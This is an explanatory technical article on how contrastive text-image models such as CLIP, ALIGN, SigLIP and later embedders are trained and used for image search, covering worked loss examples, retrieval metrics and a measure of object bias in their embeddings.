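# Contrastive text-image pretraining in CLIP and ALIGN, and the visual biases it carries into image retrieval

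## How does a computer find a picture from a sentence?

Text-to-image retrieval ranks a collection of pictures by how well each one fits a written query. A search engine can do this using the words around a picture, such as its title or tags, and Zhang, Xu and Li (2026) report in *Beyond Text* that most commercial product search still works almost entirely that way. It can also compare the query with the picture itself. Two neural networks made this practical for queries on almost any subject: OpenAI's CLIP, presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), and Google's ALIGN, presented in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Such models have since become the standard way to search images by free text, according to *ELIP* (Zhan, Liu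 and colleagues, 2025).

"People on bicycles ride down a busy street" is a caption from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, each with five descriptions written by people. When Zhan and colleagues used this caption as a query, CLIP did not rank the matching photograph in the top five. Whether that is a failure depends on which photographs ranked in the top five and why CLIP scored them higher.

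### Embeddings and cosine similarity

CLIP has an image encoder, a network that turns the pixels of a photograph into a list of numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding. A list of two numbers can be drawn on paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of 512 numbers, the length the American retailer Target uses for its products, is an arrow in a space with too many dimensions to draw, but the same geometry applies.

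Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. The computer multiplies the two embeddings number by number, adds up the products (this sum is the dot product, a · b) and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows in opposite directions. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the bicycle query's embedding was (3, 4), an arrow of length 5. Three imaginary photographs would then score as follows.

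| Photograph | Embedding | Dot product with the query | Product of the lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists in city traffic | (4, 3) | 12 + 12 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| A bicycle leaning on a wall | (5, 0) | 15 + 0 = 15 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.60 |
| A bowl of fruit | (−4, 3) | −12 + 12 = 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 |

An embedding's length doesn't affect the score. If the first embedding were (8, 6), the dot product would double to 48 and the product of the lengths would double to 50, so the score would stay at 0.96. The code that Radford and colleagues print for CLIP therefore scales every embedding to length 1 first, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine. To answer a query, the computer calculates this score for each candidate photograph and sorts the photographs from highest score to lowest.

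The cyclists, the traffic, the time of day, the lettering on a shop front and the grain of the film can all affect the same list of numbers, and the score does not show how much each contributed.

### Why the picture and the query stay apart

CLIP and ALIGN are dual encoders, meaning that one network processes the picture, another processes the sentence, and their outputs, called embeddings, are compared only to compute a similarity score. The embeddings are comparable because the networks are trained with a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of true image-text pairs relative to false ones. Since a picture's embedding does not depend on the query, an operator can compute it once, store it and use it for every later search. A new query then requires one run of the text encoder and a large number of multiplications, which computers do very quickly.

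Other models process the picture and the query together, using cross-attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh each word of the sentence against each region of the image. In *Thinking Fast and Slow*, Miech, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs and found that the cross-attention models were more accurate overall. But such a model must run again for every pair of query and picture. On one graphics processor, theirs took 4 seconds to score 1,000 photographs for a single query and 19 seconds to score 5,000. At that rate, searching a catalogue of eight million pictures would take more than eight hours. When a dual encoder first picked out ten candidates and the slower model scored only those, a query took 0.12 seconds with either collection. Processors have become faster since 2021, but the computation cross-attention requires still grows with the number of pictures scored.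 For the same reason, Jia and colleagues called cross-attention models impractical for real retrieval systems.

Search is fast because the image encoder summarises each photograph before anyone searches for it, but this limits what a query can find. A street scene with cyclists, a bus and a café gets one embedding, which has to match searches for both the cyclists and the café. If the embedding captures little about a detail, rewording the query cannot recover it.

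### From the query to the chosen picture

A typical system runs the image encoder over the whole collection in advance and stores the embeddings in an index. When a query arrives, it embeds the text and looks for the nearest image embeddings. An exact search would compare the query with every entry, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest entries with much less computation. *The Faiss library* (Douze, 2024), which describes Meta's search software, names the two main methods. Compression stores each vector in fewer bits, and non-exhaustive search examines only part of the index. Both can cause the system to miss good matches.

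Many systems then re-rank a short list with a model that needs more computation, often because it processes the query and picture together. A recent pair of models from Alibaba, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker*, works this way. The embedding model compares separate vectors by cosine similarity. The re-ranking model takes in the query and one candidate at a time and predicts "yes" or "no" for whether the candidate meets the request. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of the two probabilities. In their tests, Li and colleagues passed the top 100 candidates to the re-ranker. Zhan and colleagues also re-ranked the top 100 for CLIP on COCO, using an image encoder that takes the query into account, and the photograph that matches the bicycle caption rose to first place. This was possible only because CLIP had already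 put it among the first 100, since a re-ranker cannot recover a picture that the fast search left out.

The last step is choosing a picture from the results. A person can skip a poor first result. But if a program automatically puts the top result in a slide or article, a small difference in score can decide which picture appears.

*PinCLIP* (Beal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind at Pinterest, where people search for pictures and save them as "Pins". The system embeds the text of a search and looks for nearby Pins with HNSW, a method that links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the query. In an online test, adding this source of candidates raised the share of search sessions with a positive action, such as saving or sharing a Pin, by 0.34%. The gain was small, but the search engine already had other sources of candidates.

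Target's system is simpler. Zhang and colleagues index about eight million products and run only CLIP's text encoder when a shopper types a query. The search runs on ordinary processors, handles roughly 2,000 queries a second, and takes less than a tenth of a second for 99% of them. Shoppers see the products in order of similarity score, with no re-ranking. Zhang and colleagues report improvements in ranking, which they measured with stored search logs and human ratings, not a live experiment.

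Both companies combine a picture and its attached text into one vector. At Target, the title has an average weight of 0.65 in the first step of this process. A preference that researchers find in plain CLIP may therefore be weaker in these systems, or the text may mask it.

Not every search system uses this pipeline. *PailitaoMMSearch2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a shopping search at Alibaba in which one model takes in an image and text and directly produces a list of products. In applications that already have a mature pipeline, Alibaba mixes the model's products with that pipeline's results.

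### What Recall@K leaves out

The usual measure of a retrieval model is Recall@K, the share of queries whose correct item is among the first K results. The tester marks one picture as correct for each query, and the query is a hit if fewer than K other pictures score at least as high. A correct picture in seventh place counts towards Recall@10 but not Recall@5. Beal and colleagues apply the measure to real searches, where the correct answer is a Pin that someone saved after typing the query, and it is ranked against 1.5 million others.

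On COCO the correct answer is the photograph that the caption describes, and the candidate pool, the set of images from which the system chooses, holds 5,000 test photographs. Jia and colleagues give these figures for models without any training on COCO:

| Model | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.8% | 62.4% | 72.2% |
| ALIGN | 45.6% | 69.8% | 78.6% |

A random choice would put the right photograph first once in 5,000 queries, so both models clearly match words to pictures. The 62% of queries in which CLIP did not rank the right photograph first are much harder to interpret. COCO contains many street scenes and many tennis players, so a caption written for one photograph often fits others, but the test counts all the others as wrong. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) raised this objection before CLIP existed.

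In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how many suitable photographs COCO's labels omit. They had five models propose matches for 1,332 COCO captions and asked people to judge the proposals. With matches from an earlier dataset added, each caption had an average of 8.5 suitable photographs, where COCO marks one. That average is rough because the judges saw only photographs that at least one model had placed in its top five, which lowers it, and partial matches counted as suitable, which raises it. The omissions also affect how models rank against each other. Chun and colleagues ranked 25 models by the older COCO measures and by a new one that credits every suitable photograph. The agreement between the new ranking and one of the standard COCO rankings was only 0.47, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

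In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) trained a CLIP-type model that reached a Recall@1 of 56.3% on COCO. They showed three people each of 500 randomly chosen results that had been scored as errors, and in 70.2% of cases a majority found the retrieved photograph an acceptable match. If the sample is typical, the model's first choice was suitable for about 87% of the captions.

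Better labels remove the unfair penalty, but they do not show whether a model consistently ranks one kind of suitable picture above another. Suppose ten photographs all fit the bicycle query, five taken by day and five by night, and one of them, chosen at random, is labelled correct. A model that always ranks a daylight photograph first will be marked right one time in ten, as will a model that always ranks a night photograph first. If all ten are labelled correct, both models score perfectly, even though someone using the first to illustrate articles would get only daylight photographs. To detect such a bias, a researcher has to vary one feature of the picture while keeping its suitability constant, and measure how the score changes.

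### What counts as a visual bias

A model has a visual bias if something in the picture that the query did not ask about systematically affects the similarity score, or if the model systematically neglects something the query did ask about. The preference for daylight is a bias of the first kind. A model shows the second kind if it scores an empty road with two cyclists as high as a crowded one when the query says "busy". One odd result is an error, and it becomes evidence of bias only if the same feature moves scores in the same direction across many pictures.

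The definition ties bias to the query, so the same feature can be evidence in one search and bias in another. For the query "People on bicycles ride down a busy street", a model should favor pictures that contain a street. It may also favor them for the query "a bicycle", because bicycles and streets often appear together in photographs. This may even make the model more accurate over thousands of queries. If an object in the distance is too blurred to identify, the road beneath it makes a bicycle more likely than a sewing machine. But when the pool holds a picture of a street without a bicycle and one of a bicycle in a living room, the cue leads the model to rank the street first. A cue can therefore cause errors even when average accuracy is good, and those errors alone do not show that the model would do better without it.

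Using data from Target, Zhang and colleagues compared a search model that used product pictures and titles with one that used only titles. They scored each query by how near the top each model placed the products that shoppers had clicked on and bought. The model with pictures did better overall, with better rankings for 57.7% of queries and worse rankings for 36.3%. Pictures helped with the query "small gift bag yellow", for which the text-only model had returned red and navy bags. They did not improve average relevance for clothing. The 36.3% does not measure visual bias, because the two models were also trained differently and a ranking can get worse for many reasons.

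## How were CLIP and ALIGN trained, and what has followed them?

CLIP and ALIGN learned from pictures that already had text beside them on the web, so nobody had to label the pictures. Each training step computes an embedding for every picture and every text in a batch of image-text pairs, then calculates the cosine similarity between each picture and each text. It then adjusts both encoders so that each picture scores higher with its own text and lower with the other texts in the batch. Radford and colleagues compare each step of CLIP's training to a new classification test with 32,768 categories, each defined by one caption and represented by one picture.

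### From similarity scores to a loss

In a batch of N pairs, let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between picture i and text j. These scores form an N × N grid. The N scores on the diagonal, where i = j, belong to true pairs, and the other N² − N belong to false ones.

To turn one row of the grid into a loss, the computer divides each score by the temperature, written τ. It then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each result, which makes every number positive and widens the differences between them. Finally, it divides each number by the total for the row:

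p(text j | picture i) = exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) / τ)

The results add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. This conversion is called the softmax. The loss for picture i is the negative logarithm of the probability of its own text. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The average over all pictures is the first half of the contrastive loss:

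L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(text i | picture i)

The second half, L_text, works down the columns of the grid. It takes one text at a time and computes probabilities over the pictures. This half resembles image search, because a text has to pick out its own picture from a pool. The full loss for CLIP, as Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, write it, is the average of the two:

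L = (L_image + L_text) / 2

ALIGN uses the sum of the two halves, which reaches its minimum in the same place.

Without a temperature, the cosines would be too close together for the true text to get a high probability. Even if a picture scored 1 with its own text and −1 with every other, the exponential for the true text would be only 7.4 times as large as for a false one. In a batch of 16,384, the true text would then have a probability below 0.05%. Dividing by a small temperature spreads the scores out. Both models learn the temperature along with the encoders, starting from 1.0 in ALIGN and 0.07 in CLIP. A temperature of 0.07 multiplies every cosine by about 14. Radford and colleagues capped CLIP's multiplier at 100 because training became unstable above that.

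### A batch of three pairs

Imagine a batch of three pairs in which every true pair has a cosine similarity of 0.30 and every false pair 0.20. With the temperature at 0.07, each picture gets these numbers:

| Text | Cosine | Cosine / 0.07 | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 0.30 | 4.29 | 72.7 | 67.6% |
| Second text | 0.20 | 2.86 | 17.4 | 16.2% |
| Third text | 0.20 | 2.86 | 17.4 | 16.2% |

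The loss is −log 0.676, or about 0.39. The columns of the grid contain the same numbers as the rows, so both halves of the loss are equal. Random guessing would give a loss of log 3, about 1.10.

If the encoders stay the same but the multiplier rises to its cap of 100, the scores become 30 and 20, the exponential for the true text is about 22,000 times as large as for each false one, and the loss falls to about 0.0001. Raising the multiplier therefore makes a small lead count as near-certainty. It also increases the loss from mistakes. If a picture scored 0.20 with its own text, 0.30 with the second and 0.20 with the third, its loss would be 1.8 at a temperature of 0.07 and 10 with the multiplier at 100.

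The task is much harder in a batch of CLIP's size. Suppose the true text still scores 0.30 and all 32,767 false ones score 0.20. At a temperature of 0.07, the true text has a probability of about 0.01% and the loss is 9.0. At the cap, the probability is 40% and the loss is 0.9. Reducing the loss further requires a wider gap between the true and false scores.

### What lowers the loss

If the scores in the example were 0.90 and 0.80 instead of 0.30 and 0.20, the loss would be the same. Adding a constant to every score in a row multiplies all the exponentials by the same number, which cancels in the division, so only the differences between the texts' scores matter. Information about a picture therefore lowers the loss only if it helps to tell the picture's own text from the others in the batch, or the text's own picture from the other pictures.

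If a photograph is captioned "a red bicycle against a brick wall" and the other two captions in the batch are "a bowl of soup" and "two dogs on a beach", an image encoder could recognise the bicycle, ignore the color and the wall, and still get the same low loss. If "a blue bicycle against a brick wall" replaces the soup caption, the encoder also needs the color to identify the right caption. If no caption mentions the time of day, representing it helps the encoder only where it helps to predict something that a caption does mention.

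CLIP's training set has 400 million pairs, with up to 20,000 for each search term that OpenAI used to collect it. A term that reaches this limit accounts for one pair in 20,000, so a random batch of 32,768 would contain about 1.6 of its pairs. Texts collected through other terms may also contain the word, which raises the number. Even so, a picture of a bicycle would be compared with only a few other bicycle captions per batch, and few of those would differ from its own caption in color alone. Training therefore rewards the encoder for recognizing colors, but far less often than for recognizing objects.

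This weaker pressure can still add up over a long training run. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive training benefits from a long schedule because the loss for one picture depends on what else is in its batch, so a model can learn something new from a picture it has already processed many times.

Training also pushes hardest against the false texts that score highest, because the push on each is proportional to its probability. If one false text scores 0.28 and another 0.10, the first gets about 13 times the push at a temperature of 0.07, and about 66 million times at the cap. Researchers call these high-scoring false texts hard negatives. The model learns fine distinctions from them, provided they really are false.

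Training treats every text except a picture's own as wrong, though other texts in the batch can also fit the picture. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, call this assumption noisy and imperfect. If two captions in a batch both describe a bicycle against a wall, training pushes each picture away from a caption that fits it. Such false negatives are more likely when the batch is large compared with the dataset. When Jia and colleagues trained ALIGN further on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of captioned photographs, they cut the batch size from 16,384 to 2,048 to avoid them.

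### Two ways of collecting captions

The main difference between the two 2021 models is how their makers chose the training pairs.

OpenAI started from a list of 500,000 queries. The list contained every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, along with common two-word phrases, titles of frequently searched articles, and entries from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. It then searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of these queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query.

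OpenAI published only an outline of this procedure. Researchers at Meta later turned it into explicit rules, which *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out. A program counts how many texts contain each query. If the count is below 20,000, it keeps all of them. If the count is higher, it keeps each text with a probability of 20,000 divided by the count. A text containing a query that occurs in two million texts therefore has a 1% chance of being kept for that query, but it gets another chance for each other query it contains. As a result, rare subjects make up a larger share of the training set than of the web.

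The procedure balances words and affects the pictures only through their texts. If nine out of ten photographs with "bicycle" in their text show daylight, about nine out of ten will still do so after sampling.

ALIGN's 1.8 billion pairs come from alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. Jia and colleagues followed the procedure used for an earlier dataset, Conceptual Captions, but dropped most of its cleaning steps to get more data. They removed pornography, very small pictures and very elongated ones. They also removed texts that were shared by more than ten images, such as "1920x1080", that contained very rare words, or that had fewer than three or more than twenty words. The remaining data was still noisy, with texts such as "file frankfurt airport skyline 2017 05 jpg" alongside clear descriptions such as "motorcycle front wheel". Google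 did not balance the subjects, so they appear about as often as they do in web pages' alt-text.

| | CLIP | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 400 million | 1.8 billion |
| Selection of texts | 500,000 queries, up to 20,000 pairs each | Alt-text with light frequency filtering |
| Batch size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Pairs processed, with repeats | 12.8 billion | About 20 billion |
| Image encoder of the main model | Vision Transformer (ViT-L/14) | EfficientNet-L2 |
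| Text encoder | 12-layer Transformer | BERT-Large |

A Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches (14 pixels wide here) and uses attention to pass information between them. EfficientNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Both teams trained both encoders from scratch. CLIP's largest Vision Transformer took 12 days to train on 256 graphics processors. ALIGN spread each batch across 1,024 cores of Google's own chips, with 16 pairs on each core.

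The text encoder seems to need less capacity than the image encoder. Radford and colleagues found that the text encoder's size affected CLIP's performance less than the image encoder's did. In a smaller experiment with about 15 million image-text pairs, Cui and colleagues cut the text encoder from twelve layers to three, and accuracy on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, rose from 32.8% to 34.2%.

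### Why OpenAI gave up predicting captions

OpenAI first tried to build CLIP as a captioning model, training an image encoder together with a language model to predict the exact words of each caption. This is difficult because people write very different things beside similar pictures, and much of the training effort goes into predicting wording.

Radford and colleagues compared three training tasks by how quickly a model learned to recognise ImageNet's categories without training on its labels. A model that predicted which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, learned three times faster than one that predicted the full caption. Keeping the simple text representation but replacing prediction with the contrastive task made learning another four times faster. OpenAI chose the contrastive task because it was roughly twelve times more efficient than captioning.

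The experiment measured performance on ImageNet, which tests whether a model can name the main object in a photograph. It shows that a model can learn such categories with much less computation through contrastive training, but not that the model learns colors, positions or relations between objects equally well. Some of CLIP's successors have since brought back captioning as an additional training task.

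### The results in 2021

Jia and colleagues compared the two models on photographs and captions that neither had trained on. ALIGN's lead in finding COCO photographs looks less general beside the other results, here with zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet added:

| Zero-shot result | CLIP | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Text to image, COCO, Recall@1 | 37.8% | 45.6% |
| Text to image, Flickr30K, Recall@1 | 68.7% | 75.7% |
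| Image to text, COCO, Recall@1 | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| Image to text, Flickr30K, Recall@1 | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 76.2% | 76.4% |

Scores are higher on Flickr30K than on COCO partly because its test pool has 1,000 photographs rather than 5,000. ALIGN leads CLIP by seven or eight points at retrieving images from text, but the two models score almost the same at retrieving text from images and at classifying photographs. The reason can't be determined from this comparison because the models differ in their data, encoders and batch sizes.

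Cui and colleagues tested the effect of the data more cleanly by training the same CLIP model on two selections of about 15 million pairs each, both from the same collection of Flickr photographs. The model's ImageNet accuracy was 26.1% with the first selection and 32.8% with the second. English words made up 72% of the caption text in the first and 92% in the second. The choice of training pairs can therefore affect accuracy a great deal, even when their number and source hardly change.

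These scores are now out of date. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller CLIP model finds the right COCO photograph for 33.1% of captions. At the same size and input resolution, Google's SigLIP finds it for 47.2% and its successor, SigLIP 2, for 52.1%.

### SigLIP: a separate decision for each pair

To compute one probability with the softmax, the computer needs the scores of all the other texts in the batch, which may be spread across hundreds of processors. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this by treating each pairing as a separate yes-or-no question of whether the picture and the text belong together.

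L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(z(i, j) × (t × s(i, j) + b))

Here z(i, j) is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one. The sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), turns any number into a probability. The multiplier t has the same role as 1/τ in CLIP's loss, and b is a second learned number that shifts all the scores.

Training starts with t = 10 and b = −10. A true pair with a cosine similarity of 0.30 then has a logit of 10 × 0.30 − 10 = −7, so the model gives it less than a 0.1% chance of being a match, and its loss is about 7. A false pair with a cosine similarity of 0.20 has a logit of −8, which correctly marks it as a non-match, and its loss is about 0.0003. Almost all of the initial loss comes from the true pairs.

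The starting value of b matters because false pairs far outnumber true ones. In a batch of 32,768, each picture has one true text and 32,767 false ones. If b were 0 and all cosines were near 0, the model would give every pair a 50% chance of matching. The false pairs would then add about 22,700 to a picture's loss and the true pair only 0.7, so the first training steps would go into correcting this imbalance. With b at −10, the false pairs add about 1.5 and the true pair about 10.

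SigLIP changes the loss so that the gradient on each pair's score depends only on that score, not on the other pairs in the batch. But the encoders still lower the loss by finding information that separates true pairs from false ones. If none of the false captions in the batch mention a bicycle, recognising the bicycle is still enough to match an image to a caption that does.

Zhai and colleagues compared the two losses on the same training data and found the sigmoid loss clearly better than the softmax loss for batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the difference shrank as batches grew. The sigmoid loss performed best with batches of about 32,000, and the softmax loss did no better than that even at its best batch size of 98,000. Both performed worse with batches of about 307,000. Since the two losses perform similarly in large batches, most of the 14-point rise on COCO from CLIP to SigLIP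 probably comes from other changes, such as the training data.

Their results also show that adding more competitors to each batch does not always improve retrieval. With training data in over 100 languages, raising the batch size from 32,000 to 240,000 lowered average text-to-image Recall@1 across 36 languages from 34.9% to 32.7%. Bolya and colleagues did get better results after doubling the batch size to 64,000, and they credit the extra hard negatives. But they also doubled the number of pairs the model processed, so the gain may come partly from longer training.

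### The dual encoders in use in 2026

Contrastive training of separate image and text encoders is still the dominant way to produce general-purpose visual representations, according to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), whose model extends the SigLIP method to video and sound. Most of the dual encoders that researchers now use as standards are newer than CLIP. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) tests SigLIP 2 from Google and Perception Encoder from Meta, but uses only their image encoders because its queries are pictures. CLIP is still used, for example in Target's product search.

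Many chatbots also use these encoders to process images. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of an image encoder and a language model, and the top nine all use a version of SigLIP 2.

SigLIP 2 changes both the data and the objective. Its dataset has 10 billion images with text in 109 languages, and 90% of the training pairs come from English web pages. Tschannen and colleagues kept the sigmoid loss and added several other tasks. A text decoder learns to caption images, locate the region that a phrase describes, and describe a region given its coordinates. During the last fifth of training, the image encoder also learns to produce similar features from part of an image and from the whole, and to predict the features of hidden patches.

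These tasks train the encoder to represent details that it would not need for matching the captions in a batch. Their effect on search is partly indirect, because the text decoder and the hidden-patch task use the features of individual patches, before the encoder condenses them into the single embedding that a search system stores. The decoder is not part of the released model, so SigLIP 2 still works as an ordinary dual encoder. It scores higher than SigLIP at every size, but making it larger helps only a little on COCO. At the same image resolution, Recall@1 is 54.6% with an 86-million-parameter image encoder and 56.1% with a one-billion-parameter encoder. COCO's missing labels may partly explain why the gain is so small.

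**MetaCLIP 2** is closer to a controlled experiment on data. Chuang and colleagues kept CLIP's loss and made few changes to its architecture, but extended the word-balancing procedure to more than 300 languages, each with its own list of concepts and its own limit on common ones. Earlier attempts to train on many languages had made models worse in English. Adding the other languages also lowered MetaCLIP 2's ImageNet accuracy, from 79.5% to 78.8%, when it used an image encoder of the largest type that OpenAI released. With a larger encoder, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 81.3%. In both cases the model processed as many English pairs as before. In a 36-language test, the larger version ranked the right picture first for an average of 51.5% of texts, compared with 48.2% for SigLIP 2.

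**Perception Encoder** keeps the contrastive loss as its main objective and adds a term that makes the features stable when parts of a picture are hidden. Bolya and colleagues trained it on 5.4 billion pairs, selected with Meta's version of the CLIP procedure, in batches of 131,000. They also altered the training pictures more heavily than OpenAI had, with random crops, mirror images and changes in brightness and color saturation. The brightness changes train the encoder to match a caption to a picture whether the picture is bright or dark.

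After training on pictures, they continued with 22 million videos for which AI models had written detailed descriptions. Recall@1 on COCO rose from 53.1% to 58.1%, although the videos were a tiny fraction of the training data. A test on an earlier version of the model showed that the extra footage was not enough without text describing what was in it. Training on videos with only their original titles and descriptions lowered the score from 49.4% to 47.3%, while adding the AI-written captions raised it to 56.0%.

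Bolya and colleagues also found that their encoder's intermediate layers contain features that work well for locating objects, estimating depth and tracking movement. The final layer needs further training to provide these features in a usable form. An encoder may therefore extract a detail from a picture but keep little of it in the embedding used for search.

### Embedding models that start from a language model

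The larger change since 2021 has been to train a multimodal language model, a chatbot-type model that already takes in pictures as well as text, to produce embeddings. In January 2026, Li and colleagues introduced an open example from Alibaba, with versions of 2 and 8 billion parameters. Google followed in May with a model built on Gemini, which Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Gemini Embedding 2*.

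Gemini Embedding 2 uses one network for every kind of input. It converts a picture or a sentence into a series of vectors, averages them, and maps the average to a list of 3,072 numbers. It can also embed a picture and a text together, which CLIP cannot do because its two encoders never exchange information. For an ordinary text search, the model still embeds the query and the pictures separately, so a search engine can store the picture embeddings in advance, as with CLIP.

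Shanbhogue and colleagues also use a familiar objective, a softmax over the other items in the batch, and for many examples they add a hard negative chosen for that query. In the batch of three, adding one false candidate with a cosine of 0.28 raises the loss from 0.39 to 0.80 at a temperature of 0.07, with the other scores unchanged. The model now has to represent whatever distinguishes the true match from a similar false one. The loss also skips other items in the batch that are exact duplicates of the correct answer, which removes the most obvious false negatives.

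On the standard tests, the progress since 2021 looks like this:

| Model | Main change from CLIP | COCO text-to-image Recall@1 | Flickr30K text-to-image Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | | 37.8% | 68.7% |
| ALIGN (2021) | More data, less selection | 45.6% | 75.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (2025), largest | Sigmoid loss, captioning and patch-level tasks | 56.1% | 86.0% |
| Perception Encoder (2025), largest | More data, AI-written video captions | 58.1% | 85.7% |
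| Gemini Embedding 2 (2026) | Starts from a language model, hard negatives | 62.9% | 89.1% |

On these short captions, the best dual encoder is less than five points behind Gemini Embedding 2. The gap looks much wider on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets that also includes questions about pictures and tasks combining text with an image. *MMEmb-R1* (2026) lists overall scores of 37.8 for CLIP (coincidentally the same as its COCO result) and 65.8 for VLM2Vec-7B, an embedding model based on a multimodal language model. *Magic-MM-Embedding* (2026) attributes this kind of gap to inherent limits of the dual-encoder architecture.

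That explanation is only partly convincing for image search. The gap is largest in question answering, where CLIP scores 9.1 and VLM2Vec-7B scores 57.8, and smaller in retrieval, where they score 53.0 and 69.9. VLM2Vec also trained on data from 20 of the 36 datasets, while CLIP did not. VLM2Vec still leads 57.8 to 38.7 on the 16 datasets new to both, so its advantage is not limited to datasets it trained on, but these scores do not separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

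The plain contrastive loss has proved hard to improve on. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested eight proposed refinements on one language-model-based embedder in a controlled comparison, *What Really Works for Universal Multimodal Embeddings?* The standard loss scored 65.1 on MMEB, and seven of the refinements scored between 63.9 and 65.3. Giving extra weight to the most similar negatives made results worse, because a very similar candidate may be either a near miss or a correct answer that nobody labelled. The eighth refinement, which combined hard negatives, the removal of likely false negatives, and batches of examples that are difficult to tell apart, scored 69.0.

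The main reason to keep using smaller models is that they need less computation. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) reports that embedders with several billion parameters need too much computation for many services that must answer quickly or run on a phone. In October 2026, Google introduced a model with 744 million parameters, of which text and image search need only 439 million. Part of its training reduces the distance between its embedding of an input and the one that the larger Gemini Embedding 2 produces for the same input. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability this way, and it could also acquire its visual biases.

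## Why do objects count for more than other things in the picture?

A photograph of a cyclist shows a bicycle, the color of its frame, the weather, the time of day and the number of people in the street. Its caption probably names the bicycle and leaves out most of the rest. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, call this mismatch information imbalance. They argue that it produces object bias, in which an object's identity influences the similarity between embeddings more than attributes such as color or size do.

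Captions leave out much of what a picture shows, and this affects the two encoders differently. The text encoder can represent the whole caption, because nearly everything a caption mentions is also in the picture. The image encoder receives only the picture, so it has no information about which details the caption includes. It gets the highest average similarity by giving most weight to what captions usually mention and little to the rest.

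Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for "bicycle" and one for color, with positive values for red and negative values for blue. The caption "a bicycle" has the embedding (1, 0) and "a red bicycle" has (0.8, 0.6). If only one in five captions of red bicycles mentions the color, the average caption is

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.96, 0.12)

The picture embedding with the highest average cosine similarity points the same way. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.99, 0.12). If every caption mentioned the color, the best embedding would be (0.8, 0.6), with about five times as much weight on color. For the query "a red bicycle", a red bicycle would then score 0.72 higher than a blue one. With the weaker color signal, it scores only 0.15 higher, and a small difference in another part of the embedding can cancel that. The example ignores the false captions in the batch, which add some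 reward for encoding color.

### A measure of object bias

Earlier researchers suspected an object bias because CLIP-type models did worse on tests of attributes than on tests of objects. But an attribute test may simply be harder. Schrodi and colleagues therefore devised a measure that uses only similarities between embeddings, the Matching Object Attribute Distance, or MOAD:

MOAD = (1 / 2|O|) Σₒ [sim⁺(o) − sim⁻(o)] − (1 / 2|A|) Σₐ [sim⁺(a) − sim⁻(a)]

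O and A are the sets of objects and attributes, and |O| and |A| are their sizes. For the object "bicycle", sim⁺ is the average cosine similarity between two different pictures that both show a bicycle, and sim⁻ is the average between a picture with a bicycle and one without. The second half of the formula does the same for attributes. A positive result means that sharing an object raises the similarity between pictures more than sharing an attribute does, a negative result means the reverse, and zero means no bias.

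Take four pictures: a red bicycle, a blue bicycle, a red chair and a blue chair. Suppose their similarities are as follows.

| What two pictures share | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| The object only | 0.8 |
| The color only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.4 |

For "bicycle", sim⁺ is 0.8. Half of the pairs that combine a bicycle with a chair share a color and half share nothing, so sim⁻ is 0.45 and the difference is 0.35. For "red", sim⁺ is 0.5. Half of the pairs that combine red with blue share an object, so sim⁻ is 0.6 and the difference is −0.1. "Chair" and "blue" give the same differences, so

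MOAD = ½ × 0.35 − ½ × (−0.1) = 0.225

MOAD would be 0 if sharing a color raised the similarity between two images as much as sharing an object. Another version compares texts with each other. Neither version compares a text with an image, so MOAD describes how an encoder arranges its own embeddings and gives only indirect evidence of how a search ranks photographs.

Schrodi and colleagues surveyed 98 publicly available models, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, and found that most had a positive MOAD, which indicates a bias toward objects. Models trained on large datasets had less object bias than models trained on at most 140 million image-text pairs.

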